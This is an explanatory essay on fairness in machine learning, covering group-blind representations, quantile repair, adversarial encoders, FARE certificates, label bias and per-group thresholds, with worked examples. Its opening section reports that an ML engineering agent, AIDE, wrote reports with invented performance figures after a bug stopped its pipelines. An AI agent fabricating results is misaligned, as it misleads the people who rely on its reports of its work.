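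*Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter, 2026) tested whether general-purpose agents produce fairer models when asked to. Two agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, received more than 17,000 images of skin conditions and instructions to build a model that detects malignant ones. The instructions had four levels of detail. The simplest did not mention fairness, the next added "Be fair towards skin tone", the third specified a measure of disparity, and the most detailed also suggested methods for reducing it. Each agent ran seven times at each level.

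The researchers tested the resulting models on 656 other images, balanced between light and dark skin. The agents' models were less accurate and less fair than the best expert-written pipelines, and their AUC was at least 10 points below that of a panel of dermatologists. More detailed instructions did not narrow the gap between skin tones.

The code helps explain why. When told only to be fair, AIDE never used the skin tone column. With the most detailed instructions, all seven of its pipelines measured disparity and included steps to reduce it, often by giving more weight to less common skin tones. But the models often did little better than chance on the darkest skin, and reweighting did not fix that. In some early runs, a software bug stopped all of AIDE's pipelines from running, but the agent still wrote reports with invented performance figures.

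This is weak evidence about what agents can do with tables of data today, because the task used images and the agents ran on GPT-4.1 and similar models, which are far behind the current ones. Better models may write better code, but some of the decisions are not technical. Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Fairness be Automated?*, argue that automated tools can make it easier to compare many models and fairness measures, and let domain experts state what they want without knowing the latest methods. But most such tools start from a given dataset and measure, and harm can arise earlier, when someone defines the problem or collects the data. FairExp, for example, can search thousands of features, but a person still has to decide that marital status is inadmissible.

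## Removing group information from a representation

A developer can transform all the columns so that they no longer reveal anyone's group, instead of deciding which ones to exclude. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) proposed that an impartial party, such as a regulator, convert each person's record into a representation that hides the group. A vendor then trains any model on the converted records. If the conversion works, every such model satisfies demographic parity, even if the vendor ignores fairness or wants to discriminate.

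The promise rests on a link between decisions and guesses. Suppose someone tries to guess each person's group from the representation, and let b be the best achievable balanced accuracy, meaning the average of the shares guessed correctly in the two groups. Then for every decision rule based on the representation,

selection-rate gap ≤ 2b − 1

This holds because any decision rule can be used to guess a person's group. If a rule accepts 50% of group 1 and 30% of group 0, guessing "group 1" for everyone it accepts and "group 0" for everyone it rejects is right for 50% of group 1 and 70% of group 0. The balanced accuracy is 60%, and 2 × 0.6 − 1 equals 0.2, the gap in acceptance rates. If no guess does better than a coin toss, b is 0.5 and no rule can produce a gap.

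In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) used this link to check data against the 80% rule, a guideline of the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. A selection process fails the rule if its adverse impact ratio is 0.8 or less. A process that accepts 40% of the protected group fails if it accepts 50% or more of the other group, a gap of at least 10 percentage points. If no guess of group membership reaches a balanced accuracy of 55%, no process that accepts at least 40% of the protected group can fail.

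### Matching scores by rank

Feldman and colleagues also proposed a way to hide the group, called quantile repair. It takes a person's rank within their own group, looks up the score at that rank in every group, and gives the person the median of those scores. If F_a(x) is the share of group a that scores x or less, and F_g⁻¹(u) is the score at rank u in group g, then

repaired score = median over all groups g of F_g⁻¹(F_a(x))

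With two groups, the median is the average of the two scores. Feldman and colleagues illustrate the method with invented SAT scores. Women's scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50.

| Position in own group | Man's score | Woman's score | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations above the mean | 500 | 750 | 625 |
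| At the mean | 400 | 550 | 475 |
| One standard deviation below the mean | 350 | 450 | 400 |

After the repair, the same share of men and women pass any cut-off, and the order within each group stays the same. A partial repair moves each score only part of the way to its repaired value. With a half repair, the man with 500 gets 562.5 and the woman with 750 gets 687.5.

The effect on accuracy depends on why the scores differed. If men and women at the same rank are equally able, as in Pessach and Shmueli's example of candidates with unequal schooling, the repaired score measures ability better than the original. If the original scores measured ability equally well for both sexes, the repair discards a real difference in ability. The method provides no way to tell which case applies.

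Fully repairing the Adult data by sex lowered balanced accuracy in predicting income from about 74% to 72%. On the German Credit data, with borrowers divided at age 25, it fell from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than chance. Feldman and colleagues suspect the datasets explain the difference, since other fairness methods lost accuracy in the same way. Repairing Adult for race and sex together lowered accuracy only slightly more than the worse of the two separate repairs. Even before repair, all these models had less information than usual, because the researchers had dropped columns whose values can't be ranked, such as occupation.

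Another weakness of quantile repair is that it requires knowing each new applicant's group, and a US lender that adjusted scores by race would also risk a claim of disparate treatment. Feldman and colleagues point out that the ranking can use a grouping other than race. Texas, for example, ranks students within their high school and admits the top 10% of each class to its state university.

The method also repairs each column separately, so combinations of columns can still reveal the group, as in the earlier example of two yes-or-no features that always match in one group and never in the other.

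### Prototypes

Zemel and colleagues' method converts all the columns together. It learns a set of prototypes, which are points v₁, v₂ and so on in the same space as people's records, and describes each person by how close they are to each prototype:

P(k | x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(x, vⱼ))

Here d is a weighted distance, and P(k | x) is the probability of assigning a person with record x to prototype k. The method learns the weights separately for each group, because a feature may mean different things in each. For instance, good grades in economics might predict success at university in one community, while sporting achievement might predict it better in another.

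Training minimizes a weighted sum of three terms:

A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y

- L_z adds up, over all prototypes, the difference between the two groups' average probabilities of assignment.
- L_x is the squared error in reconstructing people's original records from the prototypes.
- L_y is the error in predicting the outcome from the prototypes.

The developer chooses the weights A_z, A_x and A_y. The second term makes the representation reusable by preserving information that may not help with the first task but could help with a later one.

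Even if L_z is zero, the guarantee covers only predictions that are weighted sums of the probabilities, like the method's own. A vendor who receives the probabilities can apply a cut-off to them instead. Suppose there are two prototypes. Everyone in group 0 has a 50% probability of the first, while half of group 1 has 90% and the other half has 10%. The average is 50% in both groups, so L_z is zero. But a vendor who accepts people whose probability of the first prototype is above 60% accepts half of group 1 and nobody in group 0.

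The impartial party could prevent this by using these probabilities to draw one prototype at random for each person and releasing only that prototype. Every rule would then satisfy demographic parity, but two people with identical records could receive different decisions.

### Training against an adversary

Comparing averages misses differences of this kind, so later methods train a second model to look for them. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015) is an early example. An encoder g turns each record X into a representation Z, a predictor h estimates the outcome from Z, and an adversary d tries to guess the group from Z. Training solves

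min over g and h, max over d: prediction loss(h(Z), Y) − ρ × guessing loss(d(Z), A)

The adversary learns to identify the group, and the encoder learns to prevent this while keeping the information the predictor needs. A larger ρ gives more weight to hiding the group.

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) showed that the adversary's objective has to match the fairness criterion. The encoder must hide group membership across the whole population for demographic parity, and among people with the same outcome for equalized odds. Training for equalized odds therefore requires recorded outcomes for the task.

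Zhao and Gordon tested an adversary of the first kind on the Adult data, where the base rates of men and women differ by 19.7 percentage points. Their bound on the sum of the two groups' error rates, described earlier for exact demographic parity, falls by the size of any selection-rate gap that remains:

error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ base-rate gap − selection-rate gap

The table compares this bound with their results. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

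| Weight ρ | Overall error | Selection-rate gap | Sum of the groups' errors | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7 | 18.9 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 19.0 | 27.8 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 11.3 | 28.6 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 3.2 | 29.5 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 2.8 | 36.0 | 16.9 |

With ρ = 5, the adversary removed five-sixths of the selection-rate gap and added less than one percentage point of error. Increasing ρ to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and hardly reduced the gap further. A developer who tried only the highest setting would greatly overestimate how much accuracy must be lost to reduce the gap. The sum of errors stayed far above the bound throughout, mainly because the features predict income imperfectly even without an adversary.

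The overall error rate does not show that errors increased more for women than for men. With ρ = 5, the error rate rose from 8% to more than 9% for women, and from about 19.5% to 20% for men. Zhao and Gordon also proved that hiding group membership brings the two error rates closer together if outcomes contain little noise and the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups. The Adult dataset does not meet these conditions well, and the difference between the error rates stayed at about 11 percentage points.

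### What a weak adversary misses

The gaps in this table come from the predictor that Zhao and Gordon trained alongside the encoder. Another vendor's predictor could have larger gaps, even if it used the same representation. If the adversary fails to guess the group, the encoder may have removed the information, or the adversary may be too simple to find it. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that a strong adversary may recover information that the encoder hid only from a weak one. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) report in *FARE* that several studies have found that adversarial methods often make representations look much fairer than they are.

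Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that if the features can take infinitely many values, no finite list of checks can guarantee that a representation contains no group information. Each check compares an average between the groups, such as mean income or the share of people above a cut-off. Two groups can match on every check and still differ in some other way.

Matching two groups so that every feature has exactly the same average in both can still leave them distinguishable. A more flexible statistical test could tell the matched groups apart in all three datasets tested: Adult, COMPAS and a set of California census records known as ACS.

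A representation that can take only d different values avoids the problem the theorem describes, because d − 1 well-chosen comparisons are enough to establish that both groups have the same distribution.

### Certificates

FARE, the method of Jovanović and colleagues, uses a decision tree to sort people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation. Suppose there are three cells, which contain 50%, 30% and 20% of group 1 and 40%, 30% and 30% of group 0. A vendor who wants to favor group 1 can create a gap in acceptance rates of at most 10 points, for example by accepting only the first cell. No model trained on these cells can produce a larger gap, however complex it is.

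In practice, the party that prepares the data must estimate these shares from a sample of people. FARE calculates a confidence interval for the mix of groups in each cell and uses the least favorable end of each interval. After allowing for uncertainty in the sizes of the cells and groups, it produces an upper limit on the selection-rate gap that holds with 95% confidence. A tree with many cells keeps more information about people, but its limit is looser because small cells have wide intervals.

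The tree chooses its splits to minimize

(1 − γ) × (mixing of outcomes) + γ × (0.5 − mixing of groups)

where mixing is 2p(1 − p) and p is the share of people in the cell who have the outcome or belong to group 1. It equals 0.5 for an even mixture and 0 if everyone is the same. The tree therefore looks for cells in which people have similar outcomes but come from both groups, and γ determines which goal matters more.

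One advantage of cells is that people can read them. In a six-cell tree built on US income data, one cell contains everyone over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science. A model trained on these six cells had a selection-rate gap of 0.5 percentage points and an accuracy of 75.1%. Models trained on cells from larger trees were more accurate, and the best came within 1.5 points of models trained on the original features.

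Jovanović and colleagues tested FARE's upper limits on the gap using health records, with age as the sensitive attribute. For one representation, their classifier had an accuracy of 79.3% and a gap of 26.2 points, while the certified limit for any classifier was 39.1 points. They trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all stayed below the limit. But some that were trained only for accuracy had larger gaps than the original classifier, so measuring the gap with a single model would have been misleading.

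A limit of 39.1 points is a weak assurance, since it would allow a vendor to accept 40% of one group and 79% of the other. More data tightens the limits, which were lower for income data from the whole United States than for California alone. The limits were often loose when the researchers reused representations for five health predictions that the encoder was not trained on. Among models with a measured gap of up to 20 points, the certified limits ranged from 48 to 73 points. When the researchers required a measured gap of at most 5 points, the limit was 12 points for three predictions but 43 and 57 for the other two.

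*Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes* (2021) proves that the mutual information between a representation and the sensitive attribute limits the selection-rate gap of any decision rule that uses the representation. It also proposes practical ways to reduce that mutual information. Jovanović and colleagues argue that most such guarantees depend on quantities that nobody can calculate exactly from a finite sample.

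### Hiding the group overall and within each outcome

So far, the aim has been to make the groups look alike across the whole population. A regulator might also want equalized odds from every model, which requires the groups to look alike among people with the same outcome. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, a representation that meets both requirements contains no information about the outcome.

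The proof needs only the definition of an average. Let p₁ and p₀ be the base rates of the two groups. Suppose the second requirement holds, so that a representation z is equally common in both groups among people with the outcome, with frequency q₁(z), and among people without it, with frequency q₀(z). Its overall frequency in each group is then

P(z | A = 1) = p₁ q₁(z) + (1 − p₁) q₀(z)

P(z | A = 0) = p₀ q₁(z) + (1 − p₀) q₀(z)

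Subtracting the second line from the first gives

P(z | A = 1) − P(z | A = 0) = (p₁ − p₀) × (q₁(z) − q₀(z))

The first requirement makes the left side zero. Since p₁ and p₀ differ, q₁(z) must equal q₀(z) for every z. People with and without the outcome then have the same distribution of representations, so no model using z can tell them apart. The argument applies to any features, including repaired columns, an encoder's output and a language model's internal activations.

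Features can meet either requirement alone and still be useful. Suppose that 50% of group 1 and 30% of group 0 would repay a loan, and that the representation is a single mark, "good" or "poor". In both groups, 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not are marked good. Among people with the same outcome, the mark is distributed identically in the two groups, and it helps predict repayment. But overall, 50% of group 1 and 38% of group 0 are marked good, a difference of 12 percentage points.

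The earlier example of the lender who knew exactly who would repay illustrates the other requirement. The lender accepted 40 people from each group of 100, so selection rates were equal. The decisions were still far better than chance, although the error rates differed.

Matsui Smola and Smola's theorem rules out a representation that would satisfy a regulator whichever of the two criteria the regulator later chose. They overstate its reach when they present it as ruling out fair feature learning as researchers usually pose it, because most of the methods they discuss aim at only one of the criteria. Zemel and colleagues asked for demographic parity, and Madras and colleagues used a different adversary for each criterion. *Fair Representation* (2021) also finds that a representation can satisfy several fairness criteria exactly only in the special case where they do not conflict, but that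 it can still guarantee all of them approximately.

### How much information a small violation allows

Matsui Smola and Smola also calculated how much a representation can reveal about the outcome if it meets the two requirements only approximately. For a yes-or-no decision, they measure this signal as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for a random one. In each group,

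signal ≤ (parity violation + separation violation) / base-rate gap

The parity violation is the gap in selection rates between the groups. The separation violation is the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates. With a base-rate gap of 0.2 and a signal of 0.6, the two violations must add up to at least 0.12. The loan example reaches this minimum, with a signal of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, a parity violation of 0.12 and no separation violation.

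The bound follows from splitting the selection-rate gap into three parts:

selection-rate gap = p₁ × (gap in true positive rates) + (1 − p₁) × (gap in false positive rates) + (p₁ − p₀) × (signal in group 0)

The first two parts together cannot exceed the separation violation. If the signal is large, the third part is large too, and then either the selection-rate gap is large or the first two parts offset the third.

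A developer can always move along this line by giving up signal to reduce the gap. In the loan example, if the developer picks half of the applicants at random and marks them all poor, good marks go to 40% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would not. The signal and the selection-rate gap both halve, to 0.3 and 6 points. This is a wasteful way to reduce a gap, because it discards as much information about the outcome as about the group.

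Because the base-rate gap is in the denominator, the same signal reduces fairness more where base rates are further apart. The table shows this for Matsui Smola and Smola's three datasets. The third column gives the largest signal they could obtain from a good risk score when they used a different cut-off for each group to equalize error rates (a form of post-processing). The last column is this signal multiplied by the base-rate gap.

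| Dataset and groups | Base-rate gap | Largest signal with equal error rates | Selection-rate gap this requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, men and women | 19.9 points | 0.63 | 12.6 points |
| COMPAS, Black and white defendants | 13.2 points | 0.31 | 4.0 points |
| ACS, white and non-white Californians | 8.6 points | 0.64 | 5.5 points |

Income is about as predictable in the ACS data as in Adult, but equal error rates there require less than half the selection-rate gap.

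Matsui Smola and Smola then trained three kinds of encoder on each dataset: one with an adversary, one based on Zemel and colleagues' prototypes, and one that penalizes differences between the groups' distributions. They trained a simple classifier on each encoder's output and measured its signal and violations. Every result fell below the bound, most of them well below. They point out that the experiment does not test the theorem, because the bound follows from algebra and no result could lie above it.

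Most of the encoders and classifiers delivered much less signal than the bound permits for the amount of unfairness they allowed, while the group-specific cut-offs came close to the bound on Adult and ACS. The cut-offs have an advantage in this comparison because they use each person's group directly. On Adult, the encoders kept most of the information about the outcome. At each method's best setting, group-specific cut-offs on a score trained on the encoded features kept 93–98% of the signal available from the original features. This does not show that the encoders had removed the information about group.

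### New applicants and new tasks

The case for removing group information from a representation once, rather than constraining each model, depends on the data being reused. A lender that builds one model for one purpose can limit its disparity directly, but a public agency that shares data with hundreds of firms cannot supervise every model they build. In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) found that a fairness guarantee generally cannot hold across such reuse.

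The first difficulty is that a representation may be used on a different population from the one it was repaired on. If an agency repairs SAT scores using all the test takers in the country, as in the example above, one college may still draw its male applicants only from the top half of men and its female applicants from the whole range. A cut-off at the repaired average of 475 would then accept all the men and half the women. Lechner and colleagues prove that any rule that doesn't treat everyone alike produces a selection-rate gap close to 100 percentage points in some population.

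That is a worst case, and small changes in the population can widen the gap only by a limited amount. If 5% of one group's applicants are replaced by people of a different kind, the gap can grow by at most 5 points. A FARE certificate has the same limitation, because it applies only to the population the sample came from. An agency could issue a new certificate for each college, but it would need data on that college's applicants.

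The second difficulty remains even if the population never changes. Suppose two lenders use the same representation, one to predict who will repay a car loan and the other to predict who will repay a mortgage. Lechner and colleagues prove that the representation cannot both allow perfect predictions for each loan and guarantee equalized odds for every model, unless the base rates are equal in both groups for both loans. (The two outcomes must be neither identical nor exact opposites.)

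To see why, we can divide people into four types: those who would repay both loans, only the car loan, only the mortgage, or neither. If the representation allows perfect predictions of car loan repayment, a mortgage lender can misuse them to decide who gets a mortgage. These decisions satisfy equalized odds only if, among people who would repay a mortgage, both groups have the same share who would repay a car loan, and the same holds among people who would not repay a mortgage. Misusing mortgage predictions to decide on car loans gives two more conditions of the same kind. Together, the four conditions require both groups to have the same proportions of the four types, and therefore the same base rates.

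The theorem is demanding because it assumes perfect predictions and requires protection against deliberate misuse. A lender who makes honest mortgage predictions may still have small error-rate gaps. Demographic parity does not depend on the outcome, so a representation that hides the group in a fixed population guarantees parity for every task, with the loss of accuracy that Zhao and Gordon's bound describes.

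Whether hiding information helps depends on who will use the representation. Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of user. For a malicious user, an extra feature can increase but never reduce the largest disparity they can create. For a user who wants to be fair, an extra feature can only add to the available combinations of fairness and accuracy. For a user who cares only about accuracy, the same feature can widen an error-rate gap when combined with some features and narrow it when combined with others, even if it is unrelated to group membership.

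## Judging accuracy when the recorded outcomes are biased

When a developer hides group information, drops a proxy or adds a feature, researchers usually measure the effect on accuracy against recorded outcomes. These records can have label bias, which means they differ systematically from the true outcomes, for instance because managers underrated one group's applicants. If past discrimination biased the records in this way, a model can score worse on them because it makes better decisions.

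Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in each group are qualified. Past managers assessed group 1 correctly but recorded 30 of the 50 qualified people in group 0 as unqualified. All the qualified applicants pass a skills test, and nobody else does. A model trained on the records, using each person's test result and group, accepts nobody from group 0, because the records list only 20 of its 50 members who passed as qualified. A corrected model accepts everyone who passed.

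| | Trained on the records | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted from group 1 / group 0 | 50 / 50 → 50 / 0 | 50 / 50 |
| Accuracy on recorded outcomes | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy on true outcomes | 75% | 100% |

(In the first row, the arrow leads from the number of qualified people in each group to the number the model accepts. For the corrected model, the two are the same.)

Biased records also distort error-rate gaps. The corrected model makes no mistakes, but it accepts 30 of the 80 people in group 0 whom the records list as unqualified, so its false positive rate appears to be 37.5% in group 0 and zero in group 1. Label bias cannot distort the selection-rate gap, which is calculated without recorded outcomes.

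### Simulations with known true outcomes

In most real data, nobody knows the true outcomes. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) therefore created data in which they knew both the true and the biased outcomes. They generated some datasets from scratch. For others, they treated the reoffending recorded in the COMPAS data as the truth and added biased outcomes that depended partly on group membership. They assumed that the true base rates were equal across groups, and sampled the COMPAS test records to match.

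Wick and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with three that reduce the gap in selection rates between groups. One reweights the training records, one penalizes the gap in the training data, and one penalizes it in extra records that have no outcomes. All four were trained on biased outcomes. The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate than the ordinary one when tested on biased outcomes, but they were more accurate when tested on the true outcomes, and their advantage grew with the amount of label bias.

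This follows from the link between selection rates and error rates described earlier. If the true base rates are equal, a selection-rate gap of 20 percentage points means that the two groups' error rates add up to at least 20%. Closing the gap removes this minimum but doesn't guarantee that the model is accurate.

The result depends on the base rates being equal. On COMPAS data where the base rates differed, enforcing fairness when label bias was small lowered accuracy even on the true outcomes. It raised accuracy only once the label bias was large enough.

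Wick and colleagues also made the training data unrepresentative by including fewer members of the protected group with a positive outcome. The two methods that measured fairness on the training data overcorrected and disadvantaged the other group. The method that used extra records kept selection rates almost equal and was more accurate than the ordinary classifier on both kinds of outcome. But those records must be free of the same sampling problem, which one of the paper's NeurIPS (2019) reviewers considered a critical limitation.

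### When the target itself is wrong

The hospital algorithm that Auerbach and colleagues re-examined is a real case of label bias. It used insurance claims to predict patients' costs in the following year, and the hospital treated these predictions as a measure of medical need. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared the algorithm's scores with the health and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

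The scores were well calibrated as predictions of cost. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, later care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the score that triggered automatic enrollment in the care program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

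Annual health spending was $1,801 lower for Black patients than for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients faced more barriers to getting care. Better features for predicting cost cannot correct this bias, because even a perfect predictor would reproduce the whole difference in spending and so rank Black patients below equally ill White patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models in the same way to predict different targets. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total costs, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic illnesses. The second model looks worse when judged by cost, because the patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the first. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the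 algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. A new target that combined costs with chronic illnesses removed most of that bias.

Developers may be able to spot a bad target before building the final model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a measure of how much groups differ under a given target. Among high-risk patients, Black and White patients differed significantly when the target was cost, but not when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

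### How extra features can make a wrong target worse

When the target is biased, adding a feature can make predictions of the true outcome less accurate. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) illustrates this with models that predict arrests in place of crime.

Suppose half of the people with two past arrests live in a heavily policed area. It takes fewer offenses to be arrested twice there, so assume that 40% of them reoffend, compared with 50% of those who live elsewhere. If police arrest 75% of reoffenders in the heavily policed area and 40% elsewhere, the rearrest rates are 30% and 20%. A model that predicts rearrest without using area as a feature gives everyone a risk of 25%. A model that uses area gives 30% and 20%, so it ranks the people who are less likely to reoffend as higher risk.

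Let d be the change in a person's prediction when the developer adds a feature, and let Y be the true outcome. If both models predict the recorded outcome as well as their features allow, the mean squared error on the true outcome changes by

average of d² − 2 × average of (d × Y)

The first term is never negative. If d tends to be higher when Y is lower among people who share the other features, the second term also adds to the error. In the example, d is +0.05 in the heavily policed area and −0.05 elsewhere, so the error rises by 0.0025 + 0.005 = 0.0075. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove that if the recording errors are random and unrelated to the features, adding a feature cannot make the best predictions worse.

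They tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model predicted costs from 150 features, and another used only the 128 that described current health, without past costs or demographic information. For every program size, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it enrolled more Black patients. Both models still predicted cost, which was the wrong target, but dropping features reduced the resulting harm.

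### Ideal data when the features are biased

Dutta and colleagues instead assume that the recorded outcomes are true, but that the features separate qualified from unqualified people less well in one group. In their exam example, a cut-off of 2 for both groups satisfied equal opportunity but raised the disadvantaged group's average error from 6.7% to 9.1%. Unqualified people in that group had a mean score of 1, compared with 0 in the other group. If their mean were also 0, a cut-off of 2 would be the most accurate for the group, with an error of 2.3%.

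Dutta and colleagues prove that such ideal data always exist when one group is less separable. Write P₀ and P₁ for the recorded distributions of features among unqualified and qualified people in that group. The ideal distributions have the form

ideal P₀(x) ∝ P₀(x)^(1−w) P₁(x)^w

ideal P₁(x) ∝ P₀(x)^(1−v) P₁(x)^v

where ∝ means "proportional to". Some choice of w and v makes the fair classifier the most accurate one on the ideal data, and makes the group as separable as the other. Setting v = 1 leaves the scores of qualified people unchanged. In the exam example, the ideal mean for unqualified people is then (1 − w) × 1 + w × 4, which is 0 when w = −1/3.

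Other distributions also meet the theorem's conditions, such as means of −2 and 6 with a standard deviation of 2, so the theorem does not establish that these ones describe the real world. Dutta and colleagues suggest choosing the pair closest to the recorded data that still makes the fair cut-off the best one. Among normal distributions with a variance of 1, that pair has means of 0.5 and 3.5. Everyone in the disadvantaged group would then score half a point lower than recorded, and the error would still be 6.7%. However, a pair's being close to the recorded data is not evidence that people's true abilities follow this pattern.

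The loss of accuracy here is also real, unlike the loss in the hiring example. We assume the outcomes are true, so lowering the cut-off to 2 does accept more unqualified people. A more informative feature could reduce that loss, but measuring accuracy on ideal data would not change who is accepted.

### Transforming features and outcomes

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, try to use real records to construct data from a "fictitious and normatively desired" world in which the sensitive attribute has no effect on the outcome, either directly or through other features.

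The developer first draws a causal graph showing which variables affect which. In a lending example, group membership might affect debt, loan amount and repayment, but not age, so the developer transforms the first three and leaves age unchanged. One method, warping, matches people by rank within their group, like Feldman and colleagues' quantile repair. But warping gives members of one group the value at the same rank in the other group, accounts for variables such as age, and changes the outcomes as well as the features. A second method, fairadapt, is similar but models the distributions more flexibly.

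Both groups then have roughly the same base rate, so demographic parity, equalized odds and equal predictive value no longer conflict. Leininger and colleagues tested this on 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin and on 25 simulated credit datasets, for which they also generated the ideal world directly. The table gives the gaps between groups in percentage points.

| Data | Selection rates | False positive rates | False negative rates | AUC |
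|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, original | 17.5 | 21.8 | 4.6 | 0.887 |
| Simulation, ideal world | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.897 |
| Simulation, fairadapt | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.886 |
| Simulation, warping | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 0.893 |
| Mortgages, original | 19.1 | 16.0 | 17.7 | 0.716 |
| Mortgages, fairadapt | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.712 |
| Mortgages, warping | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.713 |

The AUC hardly changes, but each row measures it against different outcomes, so the table doesn't show whether the models are equally accurate for real applicants. In another test, Leininger and colleagues trained models on the original data with a fairness penalty. As they increased the penalty, the AUC fell on the original test data and rose on the transformed data. This is good evidence that the transformation removed differences between the groups, but not that those differences were unjust.

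In the mortgage data, lenders had approved 67.9% of White applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. Raising the Black approval rate to match the White rate means changing the outcomes of about 19 of every 100 Black applicants from refusal to approval. If some of those applicants could not have repaid, the transformation replaces correct outcomes with wrong ones. Whether they could have repaid cannot be determined from the data, which include lenders' decisions but not repayment.

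The results also depend on the causal graph, which people may disagree about. Leininger and colleagues used six of more than 100 variables and treated every effect of race as unjust. Someone who thinks differences in debt justify different decisions would leave debt unchanged, much as Galhotra and colleagues keep admissible features, and would get different data. Leininger and colleagues acknowledge that the graph may also be wrong, for example by omitting a factor that affects several of the variables.

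### Can anyone define the trade-off away?

If researchers may choose the ideal data, they can make any trade-off disappear. In the earlier lending example, one group had 50 good borrowers and the other had 30, so accepting 40 from each caused 20 errors. Researchers could declare that the 10 good borrowers the lender refused would have defaulted and that the 10 bad ones it accepted would have repaid, and the rule would then have no errors. They could do the same for any model by declaring its predictions to be the true outcomes.

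Wick and colleagues anticipated the objection that their argument is circular. They reply that a classifier that decides at random is also fair, so assuming a fair truth does not guarantee that fairness improves accuracy. This is a good defense of their simulations, but it gives no reason to think that true base rates are equal in a particular dataset. Wick and colleagues leave that judgment to the people who use the data.

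Cooper and Abrams point out that treating the records as true is an assumption too. If accuracy measures agreement with discriminatory decisions, they argue, the supposed trade-off is tautological because it sets fairness against past unfairness. They also criticize Dutta and colleagues for accepting that observed data distort reality while assuming that the recorded labels are true. These two assumptions are compatible because Dutta and colleagues place the distortion in the features. But their theorem does not cover biased records like those in the hiring example.

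Cooper and Abrams also object to equating fairness with equal rates, because making up for past disadvantage may require treating groups differently. This objection applies to anyone who regards a world with equal rates as ideal, as well as to those who defend the trade-off.

Outside evidence can sometimes show whether the records are biased. The hospital study had direct measures of illness to compare with costs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research that measured speeding from mobile phone movements and found that the number of tickets varied between neighborhoods even after adjusting for how much people sped. They suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group if collecting it for everyone costs too much. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024) recommends that a dataset's documentation explain who created the labels and how, and highlight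 any labels at high risk of bias.

Without such evidence, Cooper and Abrams recommend stating the assumptions and varying them to see whether the conclusion changes. In the hiring example, the two models' predictions differ for only 50 people, 20 recorded as qualified and 30 as unqualified. The corrected model is more accurate if more than 25 of the 50 are truly qualified, which requires more than 5 of those 30 records to be wrong. The employer could test this by reassessing those 30 people instead of all 200 applicants.

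## Compared with adjusting thresholds and constraining training

A developer can also reduce a disparity without changing the features, by adjusting a finished model's cut-offs (post-processing) or by limiting the disparity during training (constrained training). Developers using either approach measure error-rate gaps against recorded outcomes, so biased records mislead them just as they mislead developers who change the features.

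### Setting a cut-off for each group

Suppose a lender has calibrated scores for 100 applicants in each of two groups. The scores separate good borrowers from bad ones well in group 1, but give 40 applicants in group 0 intermediate scores.

| Chance of repaying | Applicants in group 1 | Applicants in group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 20 |
| 45% | 0 | 40 |
| 10% | 50 | 40 |

In group 1, 50 applicants would repay, and in group 0, 40 would. A lender that wants to make the fewest errors accepts everyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%. It accepts 45 of the 50 applicants who would repay in group 1 but only 18 of the 40 in group 0, so the false negative rates are 10% and 55%. It makes 34 errors in total.

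Hardt and colleagues show how to close this gap without retraining the model. For every possible cut-off in each group, the lender works out what share of good borrowers it would accept and how many errors it would make. It then picks the pair of cut-offs, one for each group, that gives the fewest total errors while accepting the same share of good borrowers in both groups. Here, this pair keeps group 1's cut-off at 50% and lowers group 0's to 45%. The lender now accepts 36 of the 40 good borrowers in group 0, so both groups have a false negative rate of 10%. It makes 22 more bad loans and refuses 18 fewer good borrowers, which raises the total number of errors from 34 to 38.

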